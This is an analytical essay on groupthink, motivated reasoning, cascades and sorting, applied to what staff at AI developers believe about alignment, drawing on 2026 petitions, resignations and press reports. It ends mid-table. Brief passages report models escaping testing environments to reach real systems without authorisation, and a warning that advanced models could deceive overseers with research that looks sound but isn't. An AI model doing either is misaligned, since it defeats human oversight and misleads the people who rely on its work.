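If her colleagues deny the news and she accepts it, she loses 8 (0.8 × 10) from their work and another 2 from dread, because she expects that loss. Her total is −10. If she joins them in denial, she loses 1 from the effort and the full 10 from the work. But she now thinks there is an 80% chance that the news was good, so she expects a payoff of 6 and gains 1.5 from hope. Her total is −9.5, slightly better than if she accepts the news.

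A team member does better by responding to the news as her teammates do, whether they face it or deny it. Two teams with the same people and the same news could therefore end up with opposite beliefs, without anyone arguing for either. The deniers are much worse off, but none of them can do better by facing the facts alone. If a member's payoff depended only on her own effort, denying the news would lower her payoff by 8.5, so she would always face the news.

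Bénabou treats this dependence on colleagues, 1 − α, as a more practical definition of cohesion than Janis's. Members must share a common fate and have few ways out, but they need not like each other. He thinks the riskiest enterprises are those where people's savings, skills or reputation depend on the outcome, and where a new technology is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster. In his extension of the model to hierarchies, a manager's mistakes usually hurt subordinates more than the subordinates' mistakes hurt the manager, so subordinates tend to adopt the manager's realism or denial. This could look like the effect of a directive leader, even if the manager never discouraged an objection.

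The evidence that individuals engage in wishful thinking is better than the evidence that it spreads between them. Bénabou cites experiments in which people received objective information about how they ranked on an IQ test. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news, and a significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated reasoning across a whole firm or market.

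The closest evidence he had came from the American housing bubble. Cheng and colleagues found that managers who worked in mortgage securitisation, the business of turning home loans into investments, were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell when prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed in the market and were not just repeating what their employers wanted to hear. But this doesn't show that the belief spread from one manager to another, because people who are confident about house prices may be more likely to choose a career in mortgages.

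Private bets like these help to rule out outward compliance, but not groupthink in which members sincerely accept the group's view. Varying what people stand to lose would be more informative. In Bénabou's model, denial should be strongest among employees who own a lot of company stock or would struggle to find another job, even if they hardly know their colleagues. In Janis's theory, close contact within the group should matter more.

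A sharper test would compare projects where colleagues' overoptimism helps a person with projects where it hurts her. Bénabou predicts that their overoptimism will make her more realistic in the first case and less realistic in the second. Someone who wanted to agree with her colleagues would move towards their view in both. An experimenter could run this test by changing only the payoffs.

### Confidence from past success

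Glen Whyte (not the William H. Whyte who coined "groupthink") proposed in *Recasting Janis's Groupthink Model* (1998) that groups cause fiascos by overrating what they can do. He attributed their carelessness and taste for risk largely to collective efficacy, a group's shared belief in its ability to carry out a task, when that belief "unduly" exceeds what the group is capable of. The psychologist Albert Bandura, who developed the idea of collective efficacy, thought that such beliefs come mainly from past success.

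Past success can mislead people who are reasoning sensibly. A team that has completed 19 of its last 20 projects might expect a 95% chance of completing the next one. That is a fair estimate if the next project is similar, but the team's record is much weaker evidence about a new kind of problem. A good record can also come from luck. If 32 equally able teams each take five gambles with even odds, on average one of them will win all five and have an impressive record, despite being no more able than the others.

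Whyte's proposal is only partly an alternative to groupthink, because it still includes concurrence-seeking. He thought excessive confidence contributes to a strong tendency to seek agreement, and the group then settles on an option that is likely to fail. Group polarisation contributes to this, because members often hold a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards after a discussion. He also thought confidence may lead a group to see its choice as one between losses, and people tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

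The main change from Janis is therefore that overconfidence takes over much of cohesion's role as an antecedent of groupthink. Turner and Pratkanis describe the proposal as a way to explain why cohesion had failed to predict groupthink. A friendly group that doubts its own ability has little reason to be reckless, so experiments that made groups friendlier but not more confident might well find no effect.

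There is little direct evidence for the proposal. Koerber and Neck (2003), in *Groupthink and sports*, applied it to the Major League Umpires Association. In 1999 most major-league baseball umpires resigned together to pressure their employers, who accepted 22 of the resignations. Koerber and Neck concluded that the case supports the importance of high collective efficacy. But they studied only one decision and chose it after it had failed, so their study has the same weaknesses as the Bay of Pigs and Challenger studies.

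Whyte objected only to confidence that exceeds ability, so Choi and Kim's finding that confident teams reported better results does not contradict him. But testing his proposal requires measuring ability separately from results. Otherwise, a researcher could call a group overconfident just because it failed.

Janis thought that a group was more vulnerable when a recent failure had lowered its self-esteem, whereas Whyte's account implies that the danger is greatest after a run of successes. Schafer and Crichlow found no connection between recent failures and faulty decisions in the 19 crises they studied. This counts against Janis's prediction, but it doesn't show that success is dangerous.

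A company could test Whyte's idea by asking members separately, before any meeting, how likely their team is to finish a project, then comparing their answers with what happens. If past success causes overconfidence, the most successful teams should overestimate their chances on unfamiliar work the most, and members should already be overconfident before they talk to each other. The company could also ask them about another team with the same resources. People who overrate their own team should be less optimistic about the other one, whereas people who think the problem is easy should be optimistic about both.

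### Stopping the search too early

People can also agree too soon because they learn from one another. In one version of this, called an informational cascade, people sensibly ignore what they know and copy others. Economists have studied these cascades for more than three decades. Brown (2026), in *Behind the Paradox of Logical People Ignoring Their Own Insights*, writes that cascades compromise the work of surgeons, investors and corporate managers, among others.

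Suppose people choose in turn between options A and B, which are equally likely to be better. Each person has a private hint that is right two-thirds of the time. They can see earlier choices but not earlier hints, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own hint. If the first two people choose A, the third can infer that both had hints for A. Even if her own hint favours B, the evidence is two to one for A, so she chooses A. The fourth person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have chosen A with either hint. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position as she was, and they choose A too. There is a one-in-nine chance that the first two hints are both wrong, in which case everyone chooses the worse option.

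Something similar can happen when the same people choose repeatedly and keep receiving new private information. *Rational groupthink*, a mathematical study of such groups, shows that members may ignore their own information and repeat the same choice for long periods. Under one common assumption about the information, a group of any size whose members see only each other's actions learns more slowly than four people who share what they know. The title uses "groupthink" loosely, since the members have no wish to agree and copy each other only because they treat others' choices as evidence.

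In both cases, the problem is that people can see each other's actions but not their reasons, much as groups with a hidden profile fail because useful facts stay private. Gao and Bai (2025) found in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* that sharing everything can create a different problem.

In each round, ten managers each hired a worker from one of ten groups and learned whether the hire had succeeded. Sometimes the groups had different success rates, from 10% to 90%, and sometimes all ten had the same rate. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw everyone's choices and results.

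Gao and Bai ran this task with three kinds of manager: a computer program, GPT-4o (an OpenAI language model from 2024), and 2,000 people recruited online, who earned a small bonus for each successful hire. The program updates its estimates by the rules of probability and tends to choose the groups that look best, while still trying uncertain ones. Coloured icons stood for the groups of workers, so that participants would not bring existing prejudices to the task.

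Gao and Bai used entropy to measure how evenly the managers spread their hires across groups. Entropy is highest when every group gets the same share. To make the figures more intuitive, the last two columns of this table convert them into the number of groups that would give the same entropy if the managers had divided their hires equally among them.

| Managers | Rounds | Extra successes from sharing results, when one group was best | Groups in use when all were equal, results private | Groups in use when all were equal, results shared |
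|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability program | 1,000 | 2.1% | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 4.8% | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | 8.5 | 3.0 |

When one group was best, sharing results helped everyone. The program, for example, found the best group about 170 rounds sooner. But when all the groups were equally good, managers who shared results still hired mostly from a few of them. In over 78% of the games in which people shared results about equal groups, one group received more than half of the final-round hires.

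This happens because early luck affects everyone at once. Suppose ten managers each hire from a different group, and half of the hires fail. If the managers keep their results private, a manager whose hire failed doesn't know which other groups' hires also failed, so she may well try one of those groups next. If they share their results, all ten have the same reason to avoid the five groups whose hires failed, and those groups get few chances to show that they were only unlucky.

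Nobody in the simulation of the program was biased, withheld information or wanted to agree, so it is good evidence that learning from shared results is enough to produce this pattern. Gao and Bai found that the effect shrank when the program explored more, started with higher expectations of every group or had more groups to choose from, but it never disappeared. A revised version of the paper, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, reports the same pattern among hiring professionals.

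The results for people are harder to interpret. People concentrated their hires much more than the program did, even though they played far fewer rounds, so rational learning may explain only part of their behaviour. One participant described watching what the others were voting for and following their lead. Because participants saw choices and results together, some may have copied choices simply because they were popular.

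The method probably explains part of GPT-4o's result. Gao and Bai set the model to give the same answer whenever it received the same prompt, then gave all ten copies nearly the same information. The copies are likely to agree under those conditions, whether or not they are learning well.

The hiring task is also very different from a case of unjustified optimism. When all the groups were equally good, the managers lost nothing by settling on a few. Managers who keep hiring from a favourite group also keep seeing results from it, which should correct any exaggerated view of the group. They are more likely to stay wrong about the groups they have stopped hiring from, because they no longer collect evidence about them. The mechanism therefore explains neglect of alternatives better than it explains overconfidence in the chosen option. It could explain both where people learn quickly about small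 successes but must wait years to learn whether the whole approach works.

Neglecting alternatives is one of the defects Janis listed, so the minutes of a meeting might not distinguish early stopping from groupthink. Comparing separate teams that worked on the same problem would help more. If early luck is responsible, the teams should settle on different favourites, each of which did well in that team's first few trials. Under groupthink, the favourite would more often be whatever the leader preferred, whether or not it had the best early results.

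The other useful evidence is how people respond to new results. Someone who gave up on an option because of a few early failures should reconsider it when a good trial shows that it works, whereas Janis expected members of a group with groupthink to explain such evidence away. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants judged new facts by their existing preferences even when they were alone. A team that quickly changes its mind therefore probably doesn't have groupthink, but one that resists could be showing either groupthink or this individual bias.

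Early stopping also calls for a different remedy from hidden profiles. Members who hold different facts should share them as soon as possible, but those still testing different approaches may do better to work separately for a while, so that one team's bad luck does not lead everyone to abandon an approach worth trying again.

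## Reports of what staff at AI developers believe about alignment

Groupthink, sorting and contagious wishful thinking could each explain shared optimism at AI developers, but only if the staff are optimistic. The evidence about what they believe comes from a petition, some resignation letters, posts by well-known researchers and news reports that quote unnamed insiders. Hardly any of it comes from a representative sample of employees. Most of it also does not distinguish between the three beliefs about alignment: that it is solvable in time, that the company's own methods will work and that the company should lead.

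The date of each report also matters, because staff who were confident in 2025 may have changed their minds in 2026. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

### Surveys of outside researchers

Nobody appears to have published a poll of AI developers' staff about alignment. The nearest substitutes are surveys of researchers who mostly work elsewhere. Nolan reports that in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% for a question specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. In the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half put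 the risk at 10% or higher. According to Alexander, 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

Alexander argues that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have never worked at one. That may be true, but he has a survey for only one side of the comparison. Critics who say staff are unusually optimistic have the same problem.

The best-known estimate from inside a company comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. This is probably more pessimistic than the typical answer from outsiders in 2024, even though the figures are similar, because the survey question also covered a permanent loss of human power and, as Alexander quotes it, had no ten-year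 limit. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that other leading researchers give odds of 10%, 20% or sometimes far more.

Even so, these numbers are a poor measure of whether someone thinks alignment is solvable. A 10% chance of extinction is appalling, but someone who gives that figure may still think researchers will probably solve the problem. Another person could give the same figure because she expects governments to stop the most dangerous projects before anyone needs a solution.

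### The July petition

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the pace of automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the statement asks for a way to slow down in future and does not ask anyone to change pace now, although people often describe it as a call to slow down.

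akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the day it appeared. It had 1,134 names or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September the total had passed 1,300.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in October that Anthropic had about 3,500 employees (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*), and a month later Nolan (2026) put the number above 5,000 (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). On those figures, the 533 signatories made up between 11% and 15% of the workforce, or more if the company was smaller in July. That is a large number of signatures, but the views of most employees remain unknown. Some of those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the statement, and some may never have read it.

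Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who signed were also agreeing with their employers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that both companies officially endorsed the statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nearly a quarter of the signatories still chose to stay anonymous, perhaps because they feared consequences or disliked publicity.

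The signatories also disagreed among themselves, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Seventy people left comments, mostly about competition between companies and countries. A few wrote about the technical problem or the likely outcome:

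| Signatory | Employer | View in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, operations manager | Anthropic | Nobody yet knows how to make sure these systems stay under human control |
| Michael Tontchev, safety-testing lead | Meta | Technical controls and governance might work, but are not on track to be ready |
| Xerxes Dotiwalla | Google | We can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters |
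| Zachary Kenton, oversight research lead | Google | Overseeing AI is a tractable problem that needs more research and time |
| Jeremy Hadfield, technical staff | Anthropic | The present pace is not yet dangerous, but could become so |
| Nate Kratzer, data scientist | Meta | Good outcomes are the most likely, but the risk of catastrophe deserves serious attention |

These six people had quite different expectations but signed the same statement, so a signature is weak evidence of pessimism. The comments are better evidence because people put their names to specific views. But only 6% of the signatories commented, and people who were relaxed about AI had little reason to sign.

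### Whether researchers can solve alignment in time

Two senior alignment researchers at Anthropic have published views that differ mainly in tone. In November 2025, Hubinger titled an essay "Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem". Two months later, Jan Leike titled his "Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable". Both think the work is unfinished, and both signed the July petition. Signing is consistent with Leike's optimism, since a person who thinks a problem is solvable has reason to want more time to solve it.

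By September, Hubinger was warning that development was becoming too fast for his colleagues to keep safe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, cautioned that the world was not ready for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, as saying he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast and was unsure of the answer. His remark suggests that he had been fairly comfortable with the pace until then.

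The nearest thing to first-hand testimony of complacency comes from Jacob Coxon, who worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well, while OpenAI's had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

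Coxon could compare the two companies from the inside, which few people can. But he had left OpenAI some time before, and 330 of its staff had signed the petition in July. He was also describing employees who had never thought hard about catastrophe, which is different from having concluded that alignment is solvable. Such an employee might still tick "fairly confident" on a questionnaire, so a careless poll could mistake lack of interest for a considered view.

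The most extensive press report is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the companies. Mills reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released, and that researchers had not found technical ways to control them. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

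"Many employees" could mean dozens or thousands. People who are worried about safety are also more likely to talk to a reporter about it, so two dozen sources cannot show how common the worry is. Their accounts are still good evidence that the disagreement exists, especially since neither company denied it in its reply. Mills also asked a narrower question than whether alignment is solvable. A researcher can be sure that a particular model is unsafe to release this year and still expect colleagues to make a later one safe.

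The sources disagree about whether leaders worry more than staff. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models, wrote in reply to Coxon that concern generally rises with seniority. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both could be right if Marks meant senior researchers and the employees meant the people who run the business. The employees may also have been judging executives by their actions, since others told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

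If Marks is right, the people who speak in public are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, because journalists and readers pay most attention to senior researchers. That would help explain the contrast between alarmed leaders and relaxed staff that puzzled the LessWrong commenter.

### Reasons to exaggerate the danger or play it down

Critics suspect that the warnings are a form of advertising. VandeHei and Allen report one version of this suspicion, in which AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that protects the largest firms. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when Coxon resigned, so they had a lot to gain from looking powerful.

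Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He thought public statements understated it, because executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press and expressed fear in private. VandeHei and Allen's reporting partly supports him. They had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months, and found them increasingly "spooked". Their sources were people who had agreed to talk to reporters, but conversations over several months are better evidence of a trend than a single round of interviews after a scandal.

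If a speaker loses something by making a statement, that is some evidence that they mean it. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving, which is good evidence of Coxon's sincerity but not of anyone else's. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, but it is hard to see how Anthropic benefited when its head of alignment science announced, about ten weeks before the shares began trading, that the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

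Official statements are poor evidence of what staff believe and deserve less weight than posts that embarrass the company. Anthropic's prospectus for investors warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. OpenAI helped draft the petition, so it had a say in what its staff would publicly ask for. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies now see some regulation as inevitable and are trying to make the rules as favourable to themselves as possible, though a company doing this can also believe its own warnings.

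### Confidence in the company's own methods

The strongest evidence against uniform optimism is that people who run the alignment research have publicly said it falls short. In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Marks, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, wrote that researchers still had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

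Safety researchers have a professional interest in calling the problem unsolved, because that helps justify giving their teams more money and people. But they know the methods better than anyone else, and both men were criticising work they lead. Their distrust makes it hard to argue that the whole staff trusts the company's methods.

The companies' replies to Mills were not very confident either. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and mentioned delays to the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither spokesperson sounded as if the company thought its safety work was finished, although spokespeople have good reasons to sound modest after a summer of accidents.

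The remaining optimism rests mostly on expectations about the models themselves. Nolan reports that executives at both companies see no inherent conflict between safety and ability, because more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. When such models do go wrong, the consequences can be worse. Both companies also hope that stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe. Pachocki repeated this idea in a September post, but he also called it risky to race towards models that build improved versions of themselves.

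Little is known about how many employees share this hope. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current safety methods would then stop working. If that is right, there is reason to be wary of the bet, because a model that can deceive its overseers could also produce alignment research that looks sound but isn't.

Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, describes working at Anthropic in a junior role from October 2022 to May 2023. The company was training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and he could not see how this approach would work for much more powerful systems. He suppressed his doubts, and when he did argue, he could not win. He thought his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew that he tended to like his own grand theories too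 much.

Vendrov also remembers a colleague saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about the risk to human existence. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the subject changed. So at least two of his colleagues had different reasons for being there, even when the office held about forty people.

He warns that he was writing from memory more than three years later and that the most emotional moments were the easiest to recall. He also left long before the company reached its present size. His account is useful mainly because he reports both private doubt and leaders who listened. Someone writing only to attack Anthropic would probably have left out the leaders' response.

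### The case for leading the race

Of the three beliefs, the belief that the company ought to lead has the best evidence of being widely shared, and nearly all of that evidence concerns Anthropic. Coxon wrote that its staff were "locked in a race to get there first". He attributed this to a theory that Anthropic had the best chance of building very powerful AI safely because no rival would behave as responsibly. Marks gave fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason AI companies keep building, along with commercial pressure.

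Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the idea openly. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints, he describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing how to build AI responsibly. He argues that this works far better if the company is at the frontier, and lists things it has done for safety at considerable commercial cost. His argument may be right, but he, a former employee and a current one all describe much the same reasoning despite having very different motives.

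The fullest account comes from Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and resigned about two years later. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good could justify more and more. To someone who believes this, keeping the company ahead looks altruistic, and so does compromising on a safety principle to keep it there. Zarkesh came to think that Anthropic set a very high bar for any decision that risked falling behind.

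According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that makes models more capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to regard progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh thinks this strategy gives the company a reason to think badly of its competitors, because a kinder view of them would make its own speed harder to defend. Zarkesh sees a similar motive in individuals, because people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm.

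Zarkesh did not appreciate the extent of this "motivated reasoning" about rivals and the need to stay ahead of them until after leaving. Zarkesh thinks that shared biases are particularly hard to notice among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues. The reasoning would be much weaker if alignment were easy, because it would then matter much less who built the most powerful systems.

*Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article about the letter based on a Business Insider report, adds that Zarkesh recalled having described Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" while still working there. The English phrase is a translation of a Chinese version of a remark that Zarkesh remembered making, so its exact wording should carry little weight. The remark also concerned distrust of other companies, which Zarkesh had not realised at the time might be turning important partners into enemies.

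People who resign are not typical employees, and Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic. Zarkesh spent the months after resigning in hundreds of conversations with staff at other developers, people in AI safety and journalists. These conversations may have corrected a bias or introduced a new one. People who have given up a job also have a reason to decide that their old beliefs were mistaken. But the letter also credits Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work.

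Another departure was less informative about alignment. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 to write and study poetry. Global News quotes his remark that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". In his letter to colleagues, which he reprints in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he also said that much there had inspired him. His complaint suggests a gap between what people at the company believed and what they did, not that their beliefs were wrong.

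The Washington Post reported in November that Amodei leads Anthropic's workforce and spreads his ideas through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the passage. The newspaper credited him with establishing a "constellation of beliefs". A Chinese-language newspaper's account of the same investigation, 星島日報's *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), reports that Amodei's ideas are an important part of job interviews and compares the hiring process to an interrogation of religious believers. Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time making sure the company's culture is good, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

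A journalist made the comparison with religion, and these details are better evidence of what Amodei promotes than of what people privately accept. He has been publicly arguing that the industry must pace the frontier, so an employee who adopted all of his views would be worried about AI and would want Anthropic to lead.

Other reports suggest that the staff are becoming more varied. In August, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* that Amodei was worried about recruits joining for the wrong reasons. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people is a small sample, and former employees often prefer the company they first joined. But Amodei, as chief executive, has little reason to invent his worry about money.

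Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Adler gave no numbers and was not describing Anthropic's employees. His remark shows that many people who care about safety reject the case for Anthropic's lead, so staff who accept that case cannot assume that all well-informed people agree.

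Staff at the other developers have said much less about whether their own company should lead. Swante Scholz of Google, one of the few to address this in the petition's comments, worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Edwards-Appell, at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build systems smarter than people without international controls "insane and suicidal". Neither made clear whether they would prefer their employer to fall behind its rivals.

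### How freely staff can speak

For several years, the terms OpenAI set for departing employees made it harder to know what its staff thought. When Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, he refused to sign a clause that would have barred him from criticising the company, although Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. After an outcry that May, OpenAI said it would drop such terms and release most former employees from them. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. They asked companies to stop suppressing criticism, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against people who spoke out.

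Some of this has changed. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) gives companies' answers to a questionnaire, in which OpenAI reported a public policy, and xAI and Anthropic reported policies that they had not published. Silence from before mid-2024 is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's staff were content, and silence in 2026 is only slightly better evidence because people still have shares, careers and friendships to protect.

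Curi reported on 2 October 2026 that researchers speak remarkably freely. The most sought-after have pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars and can easily find another job. Largely permissive rules also let researchers discuss the AI race online. Researchers and other employees told her that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

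OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but attributed the company's positions mainly to how quickly its technology was advancing. Both explanations could be partly true, and the researchers have some reason to exaggerate their influence. Staff openly disagreed with company policy and the company acknowledged it, which matters more to the question of what staff believe than which explanation is right.

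The day before Curi's report, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi treats this as a sign that the company will tolerate only so much dissent. The stated reason concerned information rather than opinions, and a company that holds dangerous technology would have to act on a real leak whatever the employees thought about alignment. But colleagues who don't know the details may become more careful about what they say. Engineers with ordinary salaries have more to fear from dismissal than star researchers, so the public record could contain even less from them in future.

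## Comparing groupthink with its rivals at AI developers

Critics who think that staff at AI developers have talked one another into a shared view often use religious language, and most of them are writing about Anthropic. The magazine columnist d'Ancona (2026) titled his piece *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. An investor described Amodei as more like a religious leader than a chief executive, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), which translates a report by the technology news site The Information. Other writers explain the same agreement by money, recruitment or self-deception, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

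### Accusations that the group is to blame

The Washington Post's November investigation, excerpted on Slashdot, comes close to describing groupthink. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people who knew Anthropic's culture. The reporters described a "tight-knit culture" whose staff treat certain beliefs as "obvious, urgent and righteous": AI that surpasses people is inevitable, the United States must limit China's AI development, and Anthropic's model Claude might be conscious. They found a conviction at the core of this culture that Anthropic and Amodei know what is best for the world. One hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that the company's culture interview was a bit like being asked "are you ready for the cult".

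None of these beliefs amounts to optimism about alignment. If the reporters are right, the culture they describe would explain why staff think Anthropic should lead, but it is little evidence of whether staff expect anyone to solve the technical problem.

People arguing online about whether to work at Anthropic sometimes use the word "groupthink" loosely. In one exchange, someone considering a job there gave three reasons why an employee might share the company's outlook: like-minded people choose to join, colleagues persuade each other, and people want to keep their income. This person expected the first two to matter most and felt able to resist the third. Someone replied that people who think they can resist groupthink are often wrong, and that colleagues swayed by money can pass on their conclusions in friendly conversation. If so, social influence and self-interest would be very hard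 to separate.

Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that spending long hours among colleagues on similar pay harms a person's judgement about safety. The essay's only example is a researcher who offered to read a critical document and never found time, which could happen in any busy job. A commenter agreed that beliefs within an organisation converge, but concluded that worried people should join because they can pull everyone else towards their view. Who is right probably depends on how many worried people there are and how senior they become.

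Reluctance to criticise the companies may also have extended beyond their staff. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, describes its author finding their own old vote against a post that criticised OpenAI. The author thinks the motive was fear that the alignment community would alienate the company, and is now horrified by it. The vote was on record, so this is better evidence than most recollections, although the motive still comes from memory.

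### Explanations that do without the group

Two rival explanations do not require anyone to be optimistic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, blames incentives. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), he complains that weak regulation has left decisions about releasing models to chief executives with "enormous financial conflicts of interest". Herbst, in *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (2026), argues that people at the companies are more afraid than ever, but that the way the founders set up the companies prevents them from stopping.

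The LessWrong post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* takes this further. A company that cared only about money would regard bankruptcy and the end of the world as equally bad, since it would be worth nothing either way. It might therefore risk the end of the world to avoid bankruptcy, even if every employee would prefer it not to. It could do so by, for example, hiring people who are shy about speaking up or confining knowledge of the danger to one isolated team. The post presents these as possibilities and does not claim that they actually happen.

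An OpenAI employee in the same discussion preferred to explain it by sorting. Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, the employee wrote, and those who care a great deal often become stressed and leave. The company had roughly doubled in size every year, so newcomers from Google and Amazon formed "little googletowns and amazontowns" with their own habits. Someone else objected that if worried people stay away and those already inside feel sidelined, the company is in effect filtering them out. Both accounts involve sorting, but the second holds the company more responsible for it.

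Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues at Anthropic is the clearest case for self-deception, since it describes motivated reasoning by people who needed to believe their work was doing good.

### The same charge against pessimists

Critics make almost the same accusation against people who think AI will probably escape human control. In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, Sam (2026) directs it at two overlapping communities. Rationalists try to reason with explicit probabilities, and many gathered around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and many came to see AI as a neglected danger.

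In Sam's account, many of the companies' early technical staff came from this "highly insular culture" and hold its view of AI with something like religious commitment. They expect AI to develop alien motives and go rogue. Sam says they work, perhaps unintentionally, in ways that make their assumptions come true, and then take the results as confirmation.

Critics accuse the same companies of being cults, both for being too calm about AI and for being too frightened of it. Insularity could produce either mistake, so evidence of it cannot show which one a group has made. Pessimists outside the companies also meet some of Janis's conditions, because they share an ideology and believe they face a terrible threat. Sorting could affect them too, since people who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to spend years discussing it. A critic who counts the staff's agreement as evidence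 against their optimism should be equally suspicious when pessimists agree.

### Janis's checklist applied to Anthropic

Anthropic is the only AI developer with enough public reporting about it to try to apply Janis's full checklist. An item counts as "supported" here if some public evidence fits it and no stronger evidence contradicts it, which is a low standard.

| Antecedent | Verdict | Main evidence |
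|---|---|---|
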